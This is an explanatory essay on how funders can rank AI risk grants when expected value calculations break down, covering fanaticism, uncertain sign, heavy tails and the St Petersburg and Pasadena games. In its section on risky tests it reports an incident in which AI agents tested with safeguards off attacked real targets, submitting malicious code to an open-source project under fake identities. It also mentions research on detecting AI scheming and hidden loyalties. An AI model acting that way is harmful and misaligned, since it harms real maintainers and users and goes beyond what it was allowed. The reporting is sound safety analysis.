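# Choosing among AI risk interventions when expected value calculations break down

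## Expected value and three AI risk grants

AI risk interventions are projects, such as technical research, security work and political campaigns, meant to make disasters from artificial intelligence less likely or less damaging. The worst of these disasters, human extinction, has never happened, and nobody can run a trial to find out which projects prevent it. Funders still have to choose, and the usual method is to compare each project's expected value, which is the good it might do multiplied by the probability that it does it. For some AI risk projects, this calculation gives no answer, or one that depends on guesses about events far outside anyone's experience. Philosophers and economists have proposed several alternative rules.

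A few terms come first. An option's *prospect* is the probability distribution over outcomes that it gives, in effect a list of what might happen with a probability beside each item. *Value* is how good an outcome is, and lives, or their equivalent, will serve as the unit. *Expected value* is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

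The introductory essay *Tiny probabilities of great value* compares two charities. Charity A saves one person for certain. Charity B has a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people and otherwise saves nobody. The expected value of A is 1, and that of B is 0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 0 = 10. By this standard a donor should give to B, although B will very probably achieve nothing.

One reason to weigh outcomes like this is that the option most likely to turn out best may also risk disaster. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* illustrates this with a case from the philosopher Frank Jackson. A doctor has three drugs for a patient's minor skin complaint. Drug A will relieve it without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure it and the other will kill the patient, but the doctor cannot tell which is which. If the partial cure is worth +90, the full cure +100 and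 death −100, then A has an expected value of 90, while B and C each have an expected value of 0. The doctor should prescribe A, even though it is certain not to be the best of the three.

The word "expected" can mislead. Charity B will save either 1,000 people or none, and ten is the average over a long run of such donations. Human extinction allows no long run, so most decision theorists base the case for using expected values there on principles of consistent choice. One of these, the sure-thing principle, covers events that the chooser cannot influence. If A is the right choice supposing the event happens, and also supposing it does not, then A is the right choice even when the chooser does not know which will occur. Theorists prove from a set of such principles that a consistent chooser acts as if maximizing the expectation of some number attached to each outcome.

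That number is *utility*, which rises with value but need not be proportional to it. A donor might use the square root of the number of lives saved. Charity A then has an expected utility of 1 and Charity B has one of 0.01 × √1,000, or about 0.32, so the donor gives to A without violating any of the principles. Maximizing expected value is the special case in which utility is proportional to value, so that a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people counts exactly as much as saving ten for certain. Moving from the general theory to this special case requires a further argument, and much of the dispute over AI risk is about that step.

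### Why funders of AI risk work use it

Two features of the field make expected value attractive: the stakes are very large, and any one project changes the probability of disaster very little. A method that looked only at the likeliest result would reject nearly every project, since the likeliest result of each is that the world goes as it would have gone anyway. Multiplying lets a small change in probability count in proportion to what it might secure. *Hits-based* giving is the funders' name for backing projects that will probably fail but would pay off hugely if they succeeded. Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker known until recently as Open Philanthropy, writes in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that the possible upside of such grants, especially those against global catastrophic risks, can more than make up for how little a funder learns along the way. (Berger's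 group does not carry the maximizing all the way through. It divides its budget among worldviews instead of converting everything to one unit.)

Economists reach similar conclusions without counting future generations. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, Charles Jones starts from the roughly $10 million at which US policymakers value a life. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. If the danger falls within the next two decades, spending 5% of GDP a year to counter it could be justified. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a benevolent planner who weighs economic growth from AI against extinction. The planner would give up a substantial share of consumption to avoid even risks that look almost negligible, and a larger share when growth is faster, because there is more to lose.

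The same reasoning has a consequence that many people find hard to accept. If we keep lowering Charity B's chance of success and raising the number of lives at stake, we reach what the essay calls Charity Z, which has a 10⁻²⁶ probability of saving 10²⁷ people. Its expected value is still 10, so it still beats saving one person for certain. *Fanaticism* is the view that any probability, however tiny, can outweigh a sure good if the possible gain is large enough. Expected value reasoning implies fanaticism unless value has a ceiling, because for any sure good u and any probability p above zero, a gamble with probability p of winning more than u/p has a higher expected value than u.

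### The three grants

Suppose a funder can make one grant. If the funder does nothing, an AI catastrophe has a probability of 0.1. Catastrophe leaves a future worth 0. Survival leaves one worth V = 10¹⁶ lives, which is what ten billion lives a century would come to over a hundred million years. There are three candidates:

- The hospital grant protects hospitals from AI-enabled attacks. It saves 1,000 lives for certain and does not touch the risk of catastrophe.
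- The research grant pays for technical work on AI safety. It has a 3 in a million chance of averting a catastrophe and a 1 in a million chance of causing one.
- The campaign grant pays for a public campaign on AI policy. It has a 30 in a million chance of averting a catastrophe and a 27 in a million chance of causing one.

"Averting" means that the catastrophe would have come without the grant and does not come with it. "Causing" means the reverse.

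These numbers are all invented to keep the arithmetic easy, but their size is not absurd. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, a forum post commissioned by the charity analysts SoGive, collects estimates of what it costs to cut existential risk by a hundredth of a percentage point, or 100 in a million. For technical safety research, its own model gives a cost between $1.8 million and $1.25 billion. At those rates, a net cut of 2 in a million would cost between $36,000 and $25 million, a range that includes most grants anyone is likely to make. The top of that range is nearly 700 times the bottom, and the model's inputs are rough guesses.

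The expected value of each grant is the average, weighted by probability, of the *difference made*, which is the value of what happens if the funder acts minus the value of what would have happened otherwise. For the research grant, that difference is +V with probability 3 in a million, −V with probability 1 in a million, and zero otherwise.

| Grant | Chance of averting | Chance of causing | Net change in chance of survival | Expected value (lives) |
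|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Research | 3 in a million | 1 in a million | +2 in a million | 2 × 10¹⁰ |
| Campaign | 30 in a million | 27 in a million | +3 in a million | 3 × 10¹⁰ |

The campaign has the highest expected value, ten billion lives more than the research grant and thirty million times that of the hospital grant. Adding the value of the world without any grant, 0.9 × 10¹⁶, would raise every row by the same amount and leave the ranking unchanged.

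The three grants would rank in the same order with a much smaller V. The campaign beats the research grant for any positive V, and both beat the hospital grant once V exceeds 500 million. A funder who cared only about the roughly eight billion people now alive, and who assumed that a catastrophe would kill them all, would still value the research grant at 16,000 lives and the campaign at 24,000. A larger V lowers the probability of success a grant needs to beat the certain benefit of the hospital grant. At V = 10¹⁶, a net improvement of one in ten trillion in the chance of survival is worth as much as the hospital grant's thousand patients.

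### Gross effects and net change

The campaign's *gross effects* are its 30 in a million chance of averting a catastrophe and its 27 in a million chance of causing one. Its *net change* is the difference, 3 in a million, and only this enters its expected value. Imagine a fourth grant with a 3 in a million chance of averting a catastrophe and no chance of causing one. It would have the same expected value as the campaign. It would also have the same prospect if outcomes were described only by how the world ends up, since survival has a probability of 0.900003 in both cases. The two grants differ only if outcomes also include what the funder's own act brought about. If the campaign makes any difference to survival, the odds that it helped are 30 to 27, barely better than even. For the research grant, they are 3 to 1.

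Whether a funder ought to care about that is a moral question. But the gross effects also matter for a practical reason, because errors in estimating them can change the ranking of the grants. The campaign's net change of 3 in a million is a small difference between two much larger estimates, and nobody estimates probabilities of this kind to within a tenth. If the estimated chance of causing a catastrophe rises by a tenth, from 27 to 29.7 in a million, the campaign's expected value drops from 3 × 10¹⁰ to 3 × 10⁹, well below that of the research grant. If the estimate rises by an eighth, the campaign does harm on balance. The same one-tenth error in the research grant's chance of causing harm only lowers its net change from 2 in a million to 1.9.

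### Two ways to be unsure of the sign

Both AI grants have *uncertain direction*, meaning that the funder does not know whether the project will lower or raise the risk of catastrophe. The same worry applies to actual AI safety work, which may, for example, have advertised the power of AI to people who then rushed to build it. This uncertainty is about the effects of a particular project, so evidence about that project can reduce it.

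*Uncertain value of survival* is uncertainty about whether the future that follows survival is good or bad overall. The example has so far ignored this uncertainty by fixing V at 10¹⁶. If survival instead leads to a future worth 10¹⁶ with probability 0.6 and one worth −10¹⁶ with probability 0.4, the average is 2 × 10¹⁵, and the campaign's expected value falls to 6 × 10⁹. At even odds the average is zero, so both AI grants have an expected value of zero and the hospital grant ranks first. If the bad future has probability 0.6, the original ranking reverses, with the hospital first at 1,000, research second at −4 × 10⁹, and the campaign last at −6 × 10⁹ because it raises the chance of survival the most.

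A project can have one of these uncertainties without the other. If a grant were certain to reduce the risk of extinction, it would have no uncertainty of direction, but its value would still depend on whether survival is worth having. Studying the grant more closely would not help answer that question.

### How the calculation can fail

The calculations so far require a definite probability for each outcome and a finite average value for the future. A funder can be left without a usable answer in three ways.

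*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives the familiar formula for risk, in which expected loss equals the probability of an event multiplied by the average loss if it happens, provided that the expectation is finite. The expectation can fail to be finite even if every possible outcome is finite, because the probabilities of extreme outcomes may not shrink fast enough as the outcomes grow. If this is true of both good and bad futures, the good ones contribute an infinite amount and the bad ones an infinite negative amount, so their sum is undefined. The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson, in *The Unexpected Value of the Future* (2026), argues that our evidence about the far future plausibly supports a distribution of this kind. If V has such a distribution, neither the research grant nor the campaign has an expected value to compare with the hospital's 1,000.

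*The average exists but depends on guessed extremes.* If the funder assigns a one-in-a-billion chance to survival leading to a future of 10³⁰ lives, that possibility alone adds 10²¹ to the expected value of surviving, a hundred thousand times the original V. The ranking of the grants doesn't change if they affect only the chance of survival. But suppose V is 10¹⁶ again, without that possibility, and the campaign also raises the probability of a future as bad as 10³¹ lives are good by 10⁻²⁰. The expected loss is 10¹¹, more than three times the campaign's entire gain of 3 × 10¹⁰, and the campaign falls from first place to last. If the increase is 10⁻²² instead, the loss is only 10⁹ and the campaign stays first. It is hard to imagine what evidence a funder could use to choose between those two figures.

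*No precise probabilities are available.* A funder may have reasons to think the campaign could backfire and reasons to think it could work, but no way of weighing them that singles out a 27 in a million chance of catastrophe over 22 or 33. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how *imprecise probabilities* can represent this state of mind with a set of probability assignments instead of a single one. Each assignment gives its own expected value. If the campaign's chance of causing a catastrophe ranges from 20 to 35 in a million, its expected value ranges from 10¹¹ down to −5 × 10¹⁰. On some assignments the campaign is the best of the three grants, on others it is worse than doing nothing, and the funder has no grounds for preferring one assignment to the rest.

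## How AI safety work can help and harm

Nobody has measured a probability like the campaign grant's 27 in a million chance of causing a catastrophe. But people who fund and carry out AI safety work have described how well-meant projects could raise the risk, and some cite real cases.

Holden Karnofsky co-founded the funder Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy. He now works at Anthropic, an AI company that his wife co-founded, and has a large financial stake in its success. In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of amazing opportunities to make AI safer*, an October 2025 interview by the careers advice group 80,000 Hours, the host Rob Wiblin asked him whether the odds that a well-defined safety project does good rather than harm are nearer to 60/40 or 51/49. Karnofsky thought they were "worse than 51/49" when judged by effects on the whole long-run future, but found 60/40 more reasonable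 for someone who hopes only to affect the next few decades. As Wiblin noted, these odds apply only when a project makes some difference, and most projects will probably make none.

The research grant's odds of 3 to 1 look generous by this standard. If its 4 in a million chance of making a difference were instead split 51/49 between helping and harming, the net change in the chance of survival would drop from 2 in a million to 0.08 in a million, and the expected value from 2 × 10¹⁰ lives to 8 × 10⁸. That is still 800,000 times the hospital grant's expected value, so near-even odds don't by themselves defeat the expected value case for AI work. But a shift of two percentage points, to 49/51, would make the grant's expected value −8 × 10⁸ lives.

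### Research that speeds up AI

The longest-running dispute of this kind is about *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. People compare pairs of answers from a model, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and further training makes the first model more likely to give answers that the second scores highly. Paul Christiano worked on the method between 2017 and 2020 as a step towards making much stronger systems do what people want. RLHF also helped turn language models into products like ChatGPT. Critics say that the success of those products drew money and competitors into AI, leaving less time to make it safe.

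Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) defends his work on RLHF. He argues that RLHF mattered little commercially because imitation learning, in which a model copies examples of good answers, works nearly as well, and because others would soon have done the same research anyway. In the discussion that followed, he roughly estimated the harm, saying that if ChatGPT had raised total investment in AI by 2 to 5%, it might have brought human-level AI forward by a week or two. Conjecture, an AI safety company, rejects this kind of defence. It thinks the harms of pushing AI forward are much greater than they look, and that a merely plausible argument is not enough to justify doing so.

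A project causes only what would not have happened without it, so the claim that others would have done it anyway discounts the project's benefits as well as its harms. If rival researchers would have developed RLHF a year later, then Christiano's work also brought forward whatever safety RLHF provides by only a year. The defence works best if the safety gained from an early start was worth more than the time lost, which depends on whether the research addressed a real problem with controlling advanced AI. Christiano accepts this, and denies that progress on RLHF is automatically progress on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend.

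Safety efforts also contributed in varying degrees to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. People feared that careless developers would be the first to build powerful AI, so they wanted a careful developer in the lead. Each new company then added to the competition. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, a grant Karnofsky discussed in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*.

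Whether this work did harm depends on what the AI industry would have looked like without it. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that if everyone who shares his worries stayed away from AI companies, progress would slow only slightly, because plenty of others want to race and would attract the same investors and much of the same talent. He would welcome the slowdown but thinks the loss of careful people would outweigh it. His stake in Anthropic is a reason to check that argument closely. The argument also assumes today's industry, with its many well-funded competitors, so it is weaker for the years when there were only a few.

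### Solving the visible problems first

Safety research can hasten the release of dangerous AI systems even if it doesn't make them more capable. Wei Dai's *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) calls a problem *legible* if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough that they are unlikely to allow the release of an AI system while it remains unsolved. A problem is *illegible* if they might overlook or fail to grasp it. Solving a legible problem removes a reason to wait, so the release comes sooner and researchers have less time to solve the illegible ones.

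Suppose leaders won't release a system until its developers have stopped it from helping people make weapons, but the system also has a subtler fault that leaders don't understand and that researchers will need until 2031 to correct. If the weapons problem takes until 2032 to solve, the subtler fault will be corrected before release, but if extra funding solves the weapons problem in 2030, the system will be released with the fault. On this reasoning, work on legible problems, meaning those leaders already understand, has a low or even negative expected value, and getting leaders to understand an illegible problem is almost as good as solving it. Wei Dai adds that a project's expected value can turn negative partway through, so researchers who have made a problem legible should consider moving on to one that is still obscure.

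This argument depends on leaders delaying release until legible problems are solved. One commenter on the post doubted that they do, pointing out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot Grok caused a scandal by calling itself "MechaHitler". If leaders release their systems on schedule whatever problems remain, solving a legible problem makes the released system safer without bringing the release forward. Companies probably delay release for some problems and not others, so a funder would have to ask whether the problem a project addresses is delaying a release.

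Wei Dai also considers a reply he attributes to Christiano, that researchers may need to solve the legible problems to gain the knowledge and skills for the harder ones. Another commenter worried less about lost time than about the methods people use on legible problems, which he thought often make the illegible ones worse. His main example was RLHF. A model that learns from people's approval might, for instance, learn to hide faults that people would have noticed.

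### False reassurance and risky tests

A safety technique that works only partly can do harm if people trust it fully. Karnofsky's example is research on detecting whether an AI is scheming against its developers. A detection method might give developers a false sense of security and lead them to take risks they would otherwise have avoided. It might also attract so much enthusiasm that people drop another approach that would have worked.

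A July 2026 incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, is a small-scale example of misplaced reassurance. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a routine test of hacking ability, in which staff ran seven models a total of 122 times on a simulated network. In 10 of the runs, an AI agent took actions against real people or organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions. In the most serious sequence, the agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source software project and used fake identities to press for its approval. A human maintainer caught and rejected the code. AISI's investigation found no resulting harm, and its October follow-up (AISI, 2026) repeated that the incident had caused none.

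The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters to see the most that the models could do. It had accepted that risk with earlier, weaker models, and it admits that it did not revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports three similar incidents that summer, in which its models, also being tested without these safeguards, got into real computer systems because an outside company's test environment was set up incorrectly.

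The test runs that put a software project at risk also exposed behaviour that AISI had not seen before, and AISI responded with tighter internet controls and live monitoring. A funder could reasonably judge the test worthwhile despite the incident. Still, the case shows that a safety test can itself create danger. It is weak evidence about how often that happens and even weaker evidence about the chance of a catastrophe, although AISI says that in several instances the margin of safety was narrow and depended on people being alert.

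### Power as the price of control

Some proposals for preventing an AI disaster would leave only a few organisations able to build the most powerful systems. Helen Toner, who leads the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group in Washington, explained the attraction to 80,000 Hours in November 2025. Two leading developers can agree to slow down more easily than ten can, and a government can supervise a small industry more easily than a large one. Her objection is that if the plan succeeds, a very small group of people controls an incredibly powerful technology, and small groups with great power have a bad record. (Toner, a former OpenAI board member who voted to remove its chief executive in 2023, has some experience of trying to check such power.)

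Toner takes seriously both the danger of giving everyone access to advanced AI and the danger of concentrating it in a few hands. She describes her view as the more pessimistic one, since neither extreme looks safe. US export controls on advanced chips show how reducing one danger could increase the other. They may limit who can build dangerous systems, but Wiblin suggested to Toner that other countries will be open to exploitation if nearly all the computing power ends up in the United States. Toner thought this was probably directionally right, though she had not considered it at length.

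Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the institute Forethought, told Zershaaneh Qureshi that control over the world's main decisions could also pass to a small elite through gradual changes, without anyone seizing power. Karnofsky's worry is broader. Almost any policy either centralises or decentralises power, and he thinks this gives most work that affects policy a nearly 50% chance of doing harm. Even technical research affects policy, by changing what politicians think is possible.

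The three-grant example has no separate category for a future in which humanity survives under a permanent dictatorship. We could count that future as one of the catastrophes the campaign might cause, or as a form of survival, which would lower V. The choice matters because a campaign for strict controls could make an AI takeover less likely and a human takeover more likely, and Karnofsky thinks a human ruler might be more inclined than an AI to inflict suffering on purpose.

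### Political polarisation

A public campaign can also fail by creating opposition. Karnofsky observes that in global health, nearly everyone wants fewer children to die of preventable diseases, whereas in AI "there's some coalition that's trying to do the exact opposite" of almost any proposal. A campaign that ties AI safety to one political party or movement could lead the other side to oppose measures it would otherwise have accepted.

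There is little evidence that safety advocates cause harm by antagonizing powerful people. Karnofsky has heard many stories of good safety researchers annoying someone important, but he names no one. The closest thing to a public example may be Leading the Future, a political fund that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched in August 2025, with more than $100 million, to oppose AI rules they considered too strict. Safety advocates had pushed for some of those rules. But companies often fight regulation that threatens their business, and the backers might have spent the money anyway.

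### Why the average may still be positive

Karnofsky has doubts about single projects but still thinks AI safety is an excellent field to work in. Wiblin suggested to him that doubling the number of people on every kind of safety project would surely have better than 51/49 odds of doing good. Karnofsky agreed, because errors tend to cancel out in a large sample. Suppose each project independently has a 51% chance of doing one unit of good and a 49% chance of doing one unit of harm. The chance that the projects do more good than harm overall is about 84% with 2,500 projects and about 98% with 10,000.

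That calculation depends heavily on the projects being independent. If the whole field is wrong about something, such as whether it helps to have careful companies at the front, thousands of projects will fail together and adding more won't help. This is one reason for funders to spread their money across different approaches. One can also doubt that 0.51 is the right starting number. Anthony DiGiovanni, who collected many of these warnings in *Quotes*, thinks nobody can weigh the harms against the benefits precisely enough to tell whether the total is positive or negative without making an arbitrary choice.

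Wiblin argued, and Toner agreed, that most technical research reduces the danger of AI takeover, the danger of concentrated power, or both, without worsening either. For example, tools that find hidden goals in a model would expose a goal that emerged by accident in training, and might also expose a secret loyalty that someone had planted to seize power. Toner also favours requiring more disclosure from AI companies and training more experts in government, since both would be useful in many futures. These projects could still create false reassurance or speed up a release, but they have fewer ways of backfiring than a campaign for a particular distribution of power.

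*A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* gives a "maybe 60%" chance that the field has done more good than harm so far, but treats that estimate as easy to revise. The post considers several arguments that safety work causes harm to be weak. One is that safety efforts slow down only careful developers and hand the lead to reckless ones, which the post finds less convincing now that Anthropic has taken the lead. Another is that predictions of doom will fail and discredit the people who made them, but many safety researchers no longer make such confident predictions. A third is that stories about evil AI will end up in training data and teach models to behave like the characters. The post responds that such stories are a small part of the data, and that later training pushes models away from simply reproducing it.

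The founding of the leading companies is also weaker evidence about the next grant than about the field's past. A funder cannot repeat it, and a new research grant would speed up the industry only a little, since so many others are already pushing it forward. Technical work could still cause harm through false reassurance or Wei Dai's route, while concentrated power and polarisation are mainly risks of campaigns. This fits the example, in which the campaign is much more likely to cause a catastrophe.

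### How likely is catastrophe without the grant?

So far the example has assumed a 10% chance of catastrophe if the funder does nothing, but informed people disagree widely about this figure. Wiblin told Toner that people who know nearly everything there is to know on the subject put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control anywhere from 0.1% to 50%, and that discussion only sometimes brings their views closer. Karnofsky gives roughly even odds of things going well if the world stays as reckless as it is now.

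Surveys show a similar spread. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers how likely outcomes as bad as human extinction were. The median answer was 5%, and between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave a chance of at least 10%. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute brought 22 experts and skilled forecasters together for eight weeks to find out why they disagreed. The structured argument hardly narrowed the gap. The typical member of the concerned group still put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the typical sceptic put it at 0.12%. Both studies predate the most capable current systems, so the averages may have moved.

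This disagreement can change whether a grant does more good than harm. A project can avert a catastrophe only if one would otherwise happen, and can cause one only if things would otherwise go well. Suppose each grant averts a fixed share of those catastrophes and turns a fixed share of those good outcomes into catastrophes. To match the original figures, the research grant must avert 30 in every million catastrophes and turn about 1.1 in every million good outcomes into catastrophes. For the campaign, the shares are 300 and 30 in a million. If the baseline risk is *p*, the campaign changes the chance of survival by 300*p* − 30(1 − *p*) millionths.

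| Baseline risk | Research: net change (per million) | Campaign: net change (per million) | Highest expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | −1.1 | −29.7 | Hospital |
| 5% | +0.4 | −13.5 | Research |
| 10% | +2 | +3 | Campaign |
| 50% | +14.4 | +135 | Campaign |

The campaign does harm on balance if the baseline risk is below about 9.1%, and it does more good than the research grant only if the risk is above about 9.7%. The research grant does harm on balance below about 3.6%. Two funders could therefore agree about the campaign's effects in each situation but disagree about whether it helps, because one thinks catastrophe is more likely than the other does. Wiblin made the same point about concentrating power. Someone who puts the risk of losing control at one in a thousand would think strict control creates more danger than it removes.

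### Heavy tails and the record of past programmes

Not knowing whether an intervention will help or harm would be easier to manage if its possible effects were all of similar size. Expected value calculations face a more serious problem when the effects have a *heavy tail*, meaning that the probability of an outcome falls slowly as outcomes get more extreme. People who think that charitable projects have heavy-tailed effects often point to how much the effects of past programmes have differed.

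The standard source is Toby Ord's *The Moral Imperative toward Cost-Effectiveness in Global Health* (2013), which compares 108 health programmes by the years of healthy life they gain per $1,000. The worst gained 0.02 years, the median 5 and the best 300. The best programme therefore achieved 60 times as much per dollar as the median and 15,000 times as much as the worst. If a donor funded all 108 equally, the top fifth would produce about 80% of the benefit.

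Some of this spread is error. In 2011 the charity evaluator GiveWell checked the same estimates and found that spreadsheet mistakes had made one treatment for intestinal worms look about 100 times too cost-effective. The corrected figure was about 3 years per $1,000, which is below Ord's median. Mistakes like this are especially likely to have inflated the estimates for programmes that top a list. In *How much do solutions to social problems differ in their effectiveness?* (2023), Benjamin Todd gathered similar comparisons from health, education, climate policy and other fields, and found large differences in most of them. Allowing for such inflation, he guessed that choosing the best programmes on the available data would do only about 3 to 10 times as much good as choosing at random.

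Even a perfectly measured spread across programmes would be weak evidence about what one project might do. It describes how programmes differ on average, but a funder deciding on the research grant needs to know how widely that grant's outcomes could vary. Bed nets can be 60 times as cost-effective as another programme even if that programme has no chance of doing 60 times as well as usual. The spread would describe a single project's prospects only if the funder picked a programme at random from the list. SoGive's rough range for technical safety research is closer to what the funder needs, since it concerns uncertainty about one kind of work.

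A list of 108 programmes also contains almost no information about the far end of the tail, which determines whether an average exists. If we take Ord's figures at face value, we can fit two curves to them, each with a median of 5 years per $1,000 and a 1 in 108 chance of reaching 300. One is *log-normal*, a bell curve when plotted on a logarithmic scale. The other, above the median, is a *power law*, in which multiplying the outcome by ten always divides the chance of exceeding it by the same factor. The chance of reaching 30,000 years per $1,000, a hundred times better than anything in the data, is about 1 in 3.6 million under the log-normal curve and about 1 in 10,000 under the power law. Only the log-normal curve has a finite average, although the two curves agree exactly at both points we took from the data.

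Ord's list includes no harmful programmes either, so we can't use it to estimate how bad the worst outcomes of a backfiring project might be. And no health programme can save more people than are alive, whereas most of the 10¹⁶ lives at stake in the example are those of people who might live far in the future. Past programmes never had stakes of that size, so the case for heavy tails in AI projects has to come from arguments like Wilkinson's about how good or bad that future could be.

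## When an expected value does not exist

Two curves fit Ord's health data. One of them, the power law, has no finite average, even though every possible outcome is finite. The standard example of how this can happen comes from a gambling puzzle that the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli posed in a letter in 1713.

### The St Petersburg game

In the modern version, someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads, and the player wins 2ⁿ dollars, where n is the number of flips. The player has a 1/2 chance of winning $2, a 1/4 chance of $4, a 1/8 chance of $8, and so on. The expected winnings are

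(1/2 × 2) + (1/4 × 4) + (1/8 × 8) + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

Each further flip doubles the prize and halves the chance of getting that far, so every possible game length adds one dollar to the expected value. The game has no maximum length, so the sum grows without limit. Yet the player has a 3/4 chance of winning $4 or less, and according to *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024), few people would pay more than $20 to play.

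If the bank calls the game off after n flips without a head, the expected winnings are n dollars. A limit of ten flips gives $10, and a limit of forty gives only $40, even though the top prize is then about a trillion dollars. In *Perplexing expectations* (2006), the philosophers Alan Hájek and Harris Nover use these shortened games to argue that the full game is worth any finite price, since it is better than all of them.

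An infinite expected value can therefore still help us choose between options, but only crudely. The Petrograd game pays a dollar more than the St Petersburg game however the coin lands, so it is plainly better, yet both have an infinite expected value. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) distinguishes between many such games using hyperreal numbers, which extend the ordinary number line to include infinitely large numbers of different sizes. This helps when only the expected gains or only the expected losses are infinite. When both are, there may be no number to assign to the game.

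### The Pasadena game

Nover and Hájek introduced the Pasadena game in 2004. The coin flips are the same, but the stake is 2ⁿ/n, and the player wins it if n is odd and pays it if n is even. The player therefore has a 1/2 chance of gaining 2, a 1/4 chance of losing 2, a 1/8 chance of gaining 8/3, a 1/16 chance of losing 4, and so on. Multiplying each payoff by its probability gives

1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + 1/5 − …

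The running total in this order approaches the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. If we instead take one gain and then two losses each time, starting with 1 − 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/8, the running total of the same terms approaches half as much.

We could reach any other total too. The sum of the gains alone (1 + 1/3 + 1/5 + …) grows without limit, and so does the sum of the losses. To reach 100, we add gains until the running total passes 100, subtract one loss, add gains until it passes 100 again, and repeat. We eventually use every gain and loss, and because the terms shrink toward zero, the total approaches 100.

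Nover and Hájek argue against treating the order of the flips as the right one, using a story retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*. The bank writes each possible result and its payoff on a card, drops the cards, and picks them up in a different order. The game has not changed, so its value should not change either. *Putting Expectations in Order* (2022) argues instead that decision theory is rightly sensitive to order, but it also describes an Alternating St Petersburg game for which a fixed order is no help. In that game the usual prizes are alternately gains and losses, so the running total of probability-weighted payoffs goes 1, 0, 1, 0 and never settles. A funder thinking about the future of humanity has a harder problem still, because possible futures have no natural order.

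The usual principles of consistent choice do not settle what such games are worth either. In *Complex Expectations*, Hájek and Nover (2008) discuss a proof by Terrence Fine that they permit any finite values for the St Petersburg, Pasadena and Altadena games. A player could even value the Pasadena game above the Altadena game without violating these principles, although the Altadena game pays one unit more on every result.

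### The Cauchy distribution and the tail index

Some distributions with no average look quite ordinary. Imagine someone who stands one metre from an endless straight wall and kicks a ball towards it at a random angle. Most balls hit the wall nearby, but a kick almost parallel to the wall can land kilometres away to the left or right. The position v where the ball lands follows the *Cauchy distribution*, whose density is

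p(v) = 1 / (π(1 + v²))

The curve has no expected value, even though it is a symmetric hump centred on zero. Landing points on the right, up to a distance L, contribute ln(1 + L²)/(2π) to the average, which grows without limit as L grows, and those on the left contribute the same amount with a minus sign. The total therefore depends on how far we go on each side. It is zero if we stop at L on both sides, but approaches 0.22 if we always go twice as far to the right as to the left. There is no long-run average either, because the average position of a million kicks is exactly as spread out as the position of a single kick.

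Whether an expected value exists depends on how fast the tails of the distribution thin out. If the chance of exceeding v falls like v to the power −a, then a is the *tail index*. With an index of 2, outcomes ten times as large are a hundred times as unlikely, so the extremes add little to the average. With an index of 1, as on each side of the Cauchy distribution, outcomes ten times as large are only ten times as unlikely, so each tenfold increase in size adds as much as the one before and the sum grows without limit. With an index below 1, each increase adds more than the last. If only one tail has an index of 1 or less, the expected value is infinite. If both the good and the bad tails do, the expected value is undefined because the calculation becomes infinity minus infinity.

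### Wilkinson's model of the far future

Wilkinson argues that funders face something like the Pasadena game because of how civilisation might spread through space, even though nobody will ever offer them the game itself.

Wilkinson starts from a date beyond which we can infer almost nothing from our evidence about when particular things will happen. That date may be a thousand years away, or a billion. He supposes that life survives until then and spreads to settlements so far apart that a disaster in one cannot reach another. The accelerating expansion of the universe could eventually guarantee this by carrying galaxies apart too fast for light to cross between them. In any period, each settlement has some chance of dying out and some chance of founding another, independently of the rest. Wilkinson assumes that founding is at least as likely as dying out, and that the value of a year is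 proportional to the number of settlements in it. The total value then depends on the number of *settlement-years*, where a settlement-year is one settlement lasting one year.

If there is one settlement at the start, and each settlement is as likely to add another as to disappear, the expected number of settlements stays at one forever. Yet the settlements are certain to die out eventually, as *Introductory Lectures on Stochastic Population Systems* (2017) shows for processes of this type. The total number of settlement-years will therefore be finite, but its expected value is infinite, because every year adds one to it.

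These two facts are compatible because a few histories are far larger than the rest. The chance that any settlement is left after T years falls roughly in proportion to 1/T, while the typical number of settlements in the histories that last that long grows in proportion to T. The chance that the settlements' combined lifetimes exceed a million average settlement lifetimes is about 1 in 1,800, and the chance that they exceed 100 million is about 1 in 18,000. A total a hundred times larger is therefore only ten times less likely, which is a tail index of 1/2. *The Virgin Island Model* (2008), a mathematical study of populations that colonise untouched islands, finds the same pattern in the balanced case, where the population dies out but its expected total over time is infinite.

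So far the model has only one heavy tail. Wilkinson gets the other from uncertainty about whether an average settlement-year is good or bad, since the future might contain immense misery. At first he gives the two possibilities equal chances and equal size. The exact distribution of total value is complicated, so he works with a simpler one that has the same important features, which he names the *Aquila game*:

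p(v) = a / (b + |v|^1.5)

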